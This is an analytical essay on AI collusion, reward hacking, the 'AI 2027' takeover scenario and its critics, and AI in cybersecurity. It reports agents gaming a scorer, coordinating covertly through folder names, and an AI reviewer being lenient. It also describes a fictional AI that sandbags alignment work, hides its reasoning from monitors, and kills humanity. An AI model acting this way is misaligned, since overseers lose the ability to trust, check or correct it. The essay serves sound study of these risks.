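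The agents were working on a test of hacking skill, and many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were looking for a way to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research, also reports that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack.

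The incident is weak evidence about whether AIs with conflicting aims would strike bargains. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They wanted the same thing, and most of them gave up little by helping one another. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. Nobody had assigned these agents to check one another, so none had to betray that role to take part.

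The episode does count against the assumption that developers can easily control which AIs communicate. With only the permissions for installing software packages, the agents could leave messages in the names of folders in a shared store. Ordinary messages were enough for them to coordinate without analysing one another's code. Their coordination was far from perfect. Some joint projects broke down in conflict, and during the period METR studied, the agents never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

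The attack also shows that a refusal achieves little when a scheme can succeed without everyone taking part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but the attack went ahead. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they had to leave much of the analysis to another AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that a disguised, malicious code change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they could not rule this out. An overseer that is too lenient with similar AIs can do some of the same damage as one that colludes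 with them. A model from another developer might reduce this risk if it did not have the same bias.

### How cheating spreads between agents

An incident like this cannot show which conditions caused the agents to join in. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied the conditions in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six commercial models, though about 80% used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

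Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Honest agents either reported the faulty test or submitted correct code that failed it, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the expected wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

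| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in such a network | 2% |

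Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also cheated without one. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The cause was a statement that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

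Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much. It also gives other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats that the system had rejected. Neither explanation involves a conspiracy, because an agent that copies a cheat benefits at once and does not need anyone to keep a promise or stay silent. But a corrupt checker has to neglect its own task now in return for something later.

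The experiment with a reviewer comes closest to Drexler's proposal, and its result is partly encouraging. The workers readily copied cheating, but the reviewer, which ran on the same model, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Giving a model a different role can therefore change its behaviour. But the cheats were visible in the code, and nobody offered the reviewer anything for approving them. Despite its rejections, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheats also cheated.

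Honest agents could slow the spread if they spoke up early. When one posted a warning about a cheat in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

Vaid's results also give some support for using varied models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A team that included such a model would have had a member that reported the problem. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Developers would have to test which models report problems in the setting where they plan to use them.

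Neither the attack nor these experiments tested a bargain between AIs with different goals. Researchers could test one by giving two models conflicting goals, having one check the other's work, and letting the worker offer the checker a share of the gains. They could then vary how well each model can predict the other, whether the checker can verify the offer, and how large its reward is for reporting. It would support Yudkowsky's objection if more capable models colluded more often even when the reward for reporting was large, whereas more frequent reporting would support Drexler, at least for models that do not recognise the experiment as a test.

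## The AI 2027 takeover scenario and the dispute over the world's defences

The safeguards discussed so far mostly operate inside AI companies. If they failed, a misaligned AI would still have to deal with everyone else, including armies, hospitals, software engineers and other companies' AIs. The best-known account of how it might do so is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows AI development almost month by month. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought superhuman AI was more likely to arrive that year than in any other, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

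In the "race" ending of AI 2027, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin objects that this AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If he is right, the scenario assumes very capable AI in the threat half of its argument but not in the defence half.

### From Agent-3 to Consensus-1

The leading company is a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, which uses each AI to help build the next.

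| AI | Date | What it can do | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | First half of 2027 | 250,000 copies write and test code at superhuman speed, and research on algorithms runs ten times as fast | Guide the research, which would slow by half without them |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people | Barely follow the work, though they could still stop using the AI |
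| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 copies share a memory and are better at company politics than any group of humans | Probably pull the plug, until about the end of the year |
| Consensus-1 | 2029 | It directs the robot economies and weapons of both the United States and China | Keep their jobs in name and live on a generous basic income |

OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two or three months behind and has a misaligned AI of its own. That AI and Agent-5 each persuade their own government to build robot factories and new weapons, then propose a peace treaty. Under the treaty, both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1. People believe Consensus-1 will serve everyone, but it serves a compromise between the aims of the two older AIs. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, it releases a dozen silently spreading biological weapons in major cities and triggers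 them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

### Why Agent-3 fails to align Agent-4

Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer, yet it cannot give its successor the aims that OpenBrain intends. *AI 2027* attributes this mainly to the difficulty of checking the work. OpenBrain could train Agent-3 to be honest only about things its researchers could verify, so on other questions Agent-3 tells them what they want to hear. Its copies do try, more or less, to align Agent-4. Like the human staff, they fail because they cannot tell success from failure well enough and because the company is unwilling to give up performance for safety.

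Agent-4 is also hard to monitor. It reasons in strings of numbers that Agent-3 cannot interpret, and it has learned what looks good to Agent-3. The tests are shorter and simpler than its everyday work, so it recognises them and behaves well during them.

Even so, Agent-3 catches it. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been sabotaging the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. Worried researchers circulate a memo, and someone leaks it to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because DeepCent is close behind.

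In the scenario, the takeover therefore happens even though the overseer, Agent-3, is of some use. Agent-3 finds real but inconclusive evidence, and people decide not to act on it. A slightly better overseer or a slightly more cautious committee might have changed two votes.

Agent-4 goes on to solve the alignment problem that Agent-3 could not. It starts with about as little understanding of AI goals as people have, but it has 300,000 superhuman researchers, and within about two months it builds an Agent-5 that is loyal to it. It hides its methods from OpenBrain by giving needlessly confusing explanations. This part of the scenario is consistent, because Agent-4 is able to do alignment research but unwilling to do it for people.

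### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects to how the scenario treats the world outside the company. He accepts its pace of progress for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He points out that an infographic in the scenario shows cures for cancer and ageing, as well as mind uploading, by 2029, and argues that a civilisation capable of this should also have much better protection against disease. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

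He does not expect people to win such a war cleanly. He thinks a high chance of at least partial failure could deter an attack by an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. This fits Consensus-1, which waits unusually long before attacking because it cares about reliable success. But a patient AI could also use that time to weaken the defences that deter it.

Buterin proposes defending against disease by cleaning the air with ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light. He adds sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He estimates that these would cut the spread of airborne diseases by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to about 18, and he describes the combined effect as perhaps 10 to 20 times.

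The basic reproduction number, the usual measure of spread, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, the usual estimate is 12 to 18.

| Assumption | Total reduction | Resulting number for measles |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures work as estimated | 18 times | 0.7 to 1.0 |
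| Low end of Buterin's range | 10 times | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| High end of Buterin's range | 20 times | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| The sensors miss the disease | 6 times | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Cleaner air reaches only half of the places where people infect one another | 7.2 times | 1.7 to 2.5 |

Buterin writes that his measures would stop even measles from spreading. This is barely true with his three factors and false at the low end of his range. In the last row, half of the infections continue as before and the other half fall to a quarter of their previous number, so cleaner air cuts the total by a factor of only 1.6. The defence works against the most contagious diseases only if nearly everyone has it.

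Slowing a disease still helps a great deal. At a reproduction number of 18, one case leads to about 1.9 million new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with about 19 at a reproduction number of 1.8, which leaves far more time to respond. Buterin also says his figures are well short of what is theoretically possible.

His stronger argument is that the attack in *AI 2027* works because nobody notices the infections until it is too late, but equipment that continuously reads the genetic material in air or water could reveal an unfamiliar virus early. Current PCR tests cannot do this because they look only for known sequences. He admits that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules), but he doubts that either could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

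Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, partly agreed. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he wrote that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save space. He could imagine a war instead of a single decisive attack. But he thought that by then the AI would have both greater skill and a stronger position.

### Software and persuasion

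Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every region's defences at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, and focuses mostly on the other two, which he says pessimists tend to consider hopeless.

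He expects defenders to have the advantage in software in the long run. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent tool for finding bugs will find many, but if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before they release the code. He expects some flaws to remain because people struggle to specify what they want, and because companies will prefer extra features to security in unimportant products. Neither problem should affect the small amount of code that keeps people alive.

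He then argues from the scenario's own numbers that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as people could not make critical code secure, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible, but it does not address the concern that the AIs could write secure software and would choose not to. In *AI 2027*, nearly all those copies work for the attacker. Real evidence about AI in cyber attack and defence can test part of his optimism, but it cannot establish which side the copies would work for.

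Buterin wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by an AI analyst slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Simple versions exist, such as a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. He concedes that giving everyone such an analyst within the scenario's time frame would be very hard, but thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough.

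His picture of a duel with a master manipulator does not quite match the scenario, because *AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, and *AI 2027* says the plot would still work if it were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. It gains influence because officials already believe it is safe and because its advice is excellent. To protect them, an analyst would have to notice that mostly true and useful advice consistently favoured the adviser, since spotting lies and tricks would not be enough.

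### Who would build the defences

Most of those who replied to Buterin accept that his defences could work, but ask who would build them. Kokotajlo answers that in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The second-strongest AI that Buterin refers to exists in the scenario, but it belongs to DeepCent and is also misaligned. Kokotajlo therefore sees no contradiction in a world that can cure cancer but has weak defences, because the same few AIs produce nearly all the new technology. He had imagined that the leading companies would buy, absorb or crush their competitors during 2028, though the scenario does not describe this.

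Abram Demski similarly argues that if the best AIs are all allied against people, they can fail to produce a defence that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Demski adds that a superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any that people can imagine, so a defence against the bioweapon would not protect people from the AI.

Demski's first argument is much more useful than the second because it identifies a specific weakness, which is that the attacker is also the defender's supplier. The second would apply equally to any proposed defence. It could also favour the defence, since a superintelligence on people's side could presumably think of defences that nobody has imagined. Both arguments depend on whether people have such an ally.

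Adding more companies would not necessarily provide one. Lukas Finnveden points out that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Demski thinks that even thousands of companies might produce similar AIs, because the companies would use similar training methods and data. To collude, the AIs would still need certain conditions, such as a way to trust one another, but people could not rely on rivalry alone to stop them.

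Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences even if they could. He asks why nobody had built an AI to treat chatbot-induced psychosis, and notes that Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, let alone invest massively in fast defences. Buterin had already conceded that some of his measures were unrealistic in today's world on a short timeline, but he argued that the scenario's world could build things much faster. That answers the worry about speed but does not show that anyone would decide to build the defences.

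Governments prepare for dangers they take seriously, and in *AI 2027* they spend heavily on defence. During 2028, the United States and China build drones, robots and missile interceptors because each country's AI has told it that the other is a threat. Both countries also have the money and industry to make air filters and virus sensors, but they are preparing for the wrong enemy, and the AIs advising them have a strong incentive to keep them doing so.

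### Whether people would notice withheld research

Tom Davidson thought the AIs would struggle to hold back defensive research without giving themselves away. Suppose OpenBrain's staff want better defences because they do not want to die. They ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts' list includes an excellent project that the AI left out, the staff have some evidence that the AI is misaligned, and they can train it not to hold back.

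Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. If its leaders cared a great deal about preventing a dangerous concentration of power, he wrote, they would be developing better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make them compulsory. They are not doing this, but there is no consensus that it proves bad intent. Similarly, an AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and its critics would never agree on what this neglect meant.

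Finnveden thought the analogy depended on how many people were applying pressure. A few non-profits could not change OpenAI's course, but the government and most of civil society together probably could. If everyone at OpenBrain insisted on defensive research, they would be more like the second group. Kokotajlo conceded this, explaining that he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a handful of junior employees who did not. By this stage, the two sides disagreed more about whether the AI's owners would look for what it was hiding than about what it could hide.

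Davidson's comparison can reveal only omissions that human experts can recognise. If an AI kept quiet about a discovery far beyond them, they would not notice that it was missing from the list. But people already know about filters, ultraviolet lamps and genetic sequencing, so an AI could not conceal these by staying silent. It would have to argue against them, delay them or build them badly, and people can test whether a filter removes particles from the air. Buterin's simplest defences therefore withstand Kokotajlo's reply much better than Buterin's loyal analyst does, because the analyst is useful only to the extent that it is aligned.

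To build a loyal successor, Agent-4 learns to read the inner workings of AIs, including its own. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, pointed out that the AIs would also have to hide this method, because people who discovered it could use it to inspect the AIs they had been trusting. Lifland thought that a superintelligence could probably prevent this, but that the risk might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than people.

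### How much a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack. But he fears that a rival six months behind would still lose, because the leader might think of an attack it had missed or sabotage its preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI. However, he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

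Davidson thinks six months is tolerable because a takeover and the defences against it both need factories, robots and other physical equipment, which take years to roll out. This makes him more hopeful about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and he sees it as a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project.

The scenario's dates partly support each of them. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, and Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, about 31 months later. A rival six months behind would have an equally capable AI by May 2028, leaving about 25 months to install sensors and filters. Davidson seems to be right about construction.

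But the same scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control. By then Agent-5 has begun to win over senior officials, and within another six months its copies have done the equivalent of a century of thinking. A rival that arrived in May 2028 would face a government that took its advice from Agent-5, which could recommend a merger or a new regulation that put the rival out of business. A six-month delay may hardly matter for physical defences, but even two months could be too long in the contest for political trust.

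Kokotajlo adds that secure computers would not be enough to protect a country. France might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still face a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin's defences can prevent a sudden, complete victory, but winning a long war would take an economy about as large as the attacker's.

### A rival one month behind

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. They later merge, and their shared AI, Elara-3, turns out to be mostly aligned.

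The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy has allied itself with DeepCent's AI. The copy offers its services to dozens of governments, gains influence over weapons in more than a dozen countries and helps terrorist groups make viruses. Still, the two misaligned AIs give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that depends on turning people against one another. Elara-3 would soon overtake them if they waited, so they accept a deal in which they get three-quarters of outer space and Elara-3 gets Earth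 and the rest of space on behalf of the United States and its allies.

In this story the misaligned AI is as formidable as before, and people survive because they have a trustworthy AI of similar ability. But in the new scenario alignment is also slightly easier and the government more competent, and its main author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Comparing the two scenarios therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the trustworthy AI. Like *AI 2027*, the new scenario can show that its assumptions are consistent with each other, but not that they are true.

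An aligned AI and a misaligned AI of equal ability would not be evenly matched. The AI Futures Project suggests that an aligned AI benefits from telling the truth, which is easier to keep consistent than a false story, and from human support, which brings it more computing power. A misaligned AI can concentrate on whatever is easier to attack than to defend, and does not have to ask permission or obey the law.

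In his comments on the new scenario, Kokotajlo also admitted a flaw in the hopeful "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 lets people shut it down. He thought Agent-4, which outmanoeuvres everyone at OpenBrain in the race ending, would probably find some way to resist. This flaw is the opposite of the one Buterin alleged.

### People and their tools

Grace made a more general version of Buterin's point three years earlier, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that an advanced AI should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the time. An AI agent that made pictures would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tools with the same abilities as an AI with its own goals, that AI may never gain an overwhelming advantage.

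Grace concluded that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, not that people would necessarily win. She also listed reasons an agent might keep an edge: there may be no equivalent tool, an agent can fit each step of a job to the final goal, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. She expected the last advantage to matter little for large, one-off tasks such as advanced science, and more in fast-changing strategic situations. A struggle for control could easily be such a situation.

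She also doubted that an AI somewhat cleverer than a person could outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, working on it. This is a good objection to stories about a single brilliant machine, but it is weaker against *AI 2027*, where 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share one memory. Grace allows that an entity on the scale of a society could match a society's achievements.

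The scenario poses a stronger challenge to Grace's point about tools. The people in it have the best AI tools in history, but those tools are Agent-5. Grace had in mind tools without goals of their own, and she expected people to prefer them to cleverer agents whenever trust was important. OpenBrain's safety team proposes something like this when it asks to go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent AI, even if it is less capable. The company refuses because it might lose the race. Grace's comparison supports the defence half only if people keep some capable tools they can trust and are willing to use them even when more capable ones are available.

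### Whether the sceptics make the reverse error

Buterin thinks AI will be powerful both as a threat and as a defence. Other critics of takeover scenarios expect AI to change the world much more slowly. They would make the opposite mistake to the one he alleges if they relied on AI to detect new viruses and repair software but dismissed the idea that AI could help anyone make the viruses or break the software.

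Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of this kind. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which nobody thinks of as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, and they distinguish an AI's capability from the power that people give it. They want policy to focus on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that trying to keep advanced AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

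In their follow-up, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more about AI's abilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can easily verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

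These authors mostly avoid the reverse error, because their defences do not depend on highly capable AI. They recommend audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what an AI can access. Engineers used safeguards like these long before capable AI existed, and could apply them whether AI turns out to be strong or weak.

However, the slow adoption they describe could hinder defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Those trials would delay a new vaccine but not the release of a virus. Defenders may also have to fit filters in millions of buildings, while an attacker might need only one laboratory. Attackers face constraints too, such as the need for laboratory skill, materials and secrecy, but a sceptic has to show that these are at least as restrictive as the defenders' constraints.

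Slow adoption of AI protects people from some threats more than others. The takeover in *AI 2027* requires governments to let AI run their cyber defences, weapons and factories, so slow adoption would be a major obstacle to it. It would do much less to stop a small group that wanted to make a pathogen with AI's help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI experts it asked said their biggest fear was a pathogen made this way before systems to detect and prevent it were ready. Axios calls this plausible but not likely. It also cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%.

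AI's uneven ability on verifiable and open-ended tasks can justify some difference between what the threat and defence halves assume. Finding a bug or recognising an unfamiliar virus has a fairly clear test of success, while steering several governments towards a takeover for three years does not. A sceptic can therefore consistently expect AI to be good at defence but bad at carrying out a takeover. This reasoning is little reassurance against human attackers, who can supply the long-term plan themselves and leave the verifiable parts to the AI.

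The sceptics' view of the world's preparedness also depends on their timetable. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan writes of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". The follow-up of November 2026 calls resilience the most neglected part of the world's defences. It is reasonable to be relaxed about a neglected defence if there are decades to build it, but much less so if dangerous abilities spread within a few years.

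Buterin reaches a similar policy from the opposite view of AI's power. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over any central system built to hunt down threats. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is a danger of this type, and that people will be safe only if the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, though he can accept misalignment in weaker ones.

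## Cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same models

Buterin expects software to favour defenders in the long run, and events in cybersecurity have begun to test claims like this. By 2026, companies, volunteers and criminals could all use AI to find software flaws, and sometimes they used the same models. Researchers can therefore use data rather than scenarios to compare how AI helps attackers and defenders.

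### From finding a flaw to closing it

Attackers and defenders both benefit from finding a vulnerability, a weakness in software that someone could abuse. The attacker then has to build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the weakness. The defender has to confirm that the weakness is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get the fix onto every machine that runs the software.

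Each side's work can also help the other. A working exploit proves to defenders that a suspected flaw is real, so they waste less time on false alarms. A published fix, or patch, can reveal the flaw to attackers before users install the patch. When Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, the model built working exploits from eight of them. Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. According to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), attackers began using a flaw in the website software WordPress about an hour and a half after its developers released the fix in July.

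### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

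Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to use them first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that by May 22 about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

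Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws by May 22 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
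| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers preferred to get them straight away. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company pointed out that many of its reports were recent and that it probably missed some patches, but acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

Maintainers have not cleared the backlog. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and another 2,096 reported flaws that nobody had confirmed as fixed. At about 40 fixes a month, fixing the rest would take more than four years. By then Anthropic had found over 26,000 possible flaws,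 and most had not reached a maintainer.

Companies can be much faster when they repair their own code. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI can therefore speed up repair as well as discovery, but someone needs the time and authority to accept the fixes, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer.

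### What Mythos Preview changed

Some critics doubted that the model was special. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denied that it was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to check. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, assessed the model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them, and reached a different conclusion about each.

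For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

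The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although a flaw is easier to recognise when somebody already knows it is there.

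Epoch AI's other example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited. Several AI tools had already scanned its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This suggests that the earlier tools were good, but they may have left little to find, so curl is a poor test of how much better Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That could matter a great deal to maintainers who have no time to spare.

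The review's clearer result on exploitation does not establish that AI helps attackers more, because researchers have built far more tests of exploitation. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index focuses explicitly on defence, and the best models had nearly mastered every good public test of finding flaws in source code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks, but those networks have no active defenders. Scores on such tests indicate how well a model can attack, but they are weak evidence of how it would fare against a defender using the same model.

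### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, attackers and defenders faced a much larger test from PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites.

- In 2024, researchers found the bugs, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them unfixed, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*.
- Earlier in 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. They told the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, and a months-long effort began to get fixes to the largest web hosts before attackers learned of the flaws.
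- On October 17, Amazon recorded an attempted attack, four days before the public fixes.
- On October 20, details leaked. The Hacker News reports that the full disclosure had been due on October 22.
- On October 21, the PHP team released the fixes. Mass attack activity began shortly afterwards, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and whether the fix had installed.
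- By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*.
- On November 23, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a further flaw that reopened the same route.

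AI made the most difference at the exploitation stage, where Epoch AI had found the clearest improvement. The bugs had gone unfixed for two years because they seemed impossible to exploit. Once AI helped researchers exploit them, they threatened much of the web. Any software project may now have to recheck old bugs that it once judged unexploitable.

Defenders avoided the worst mainly because friendly researchers built the exploits before most attackers did, and because the details stayed secret long enough for the big hosts to prepare. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass hacking, also credits luck. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the attempt on October 17 suggests that at least one skilled group had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. The lack of known break-ins on October 22 is only modestly reassuring, because a careful intruder tries to leave no trace.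 *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by October 26.

Money for repairs has not kept up with the number of reports. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team that depends on a grant. More AI-generated bug reports do not help such an organisation much unless it also gets more people, or tools it trusts, to handle them.

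### Weaknesses in cryptography

A weakness does far less damage if defenders find it before anyone relies on the software. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to resist attack by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

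Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew it the next day. An attacker who had found the weakness first could have kept it secret and waited for the scheme to be widely adopted.

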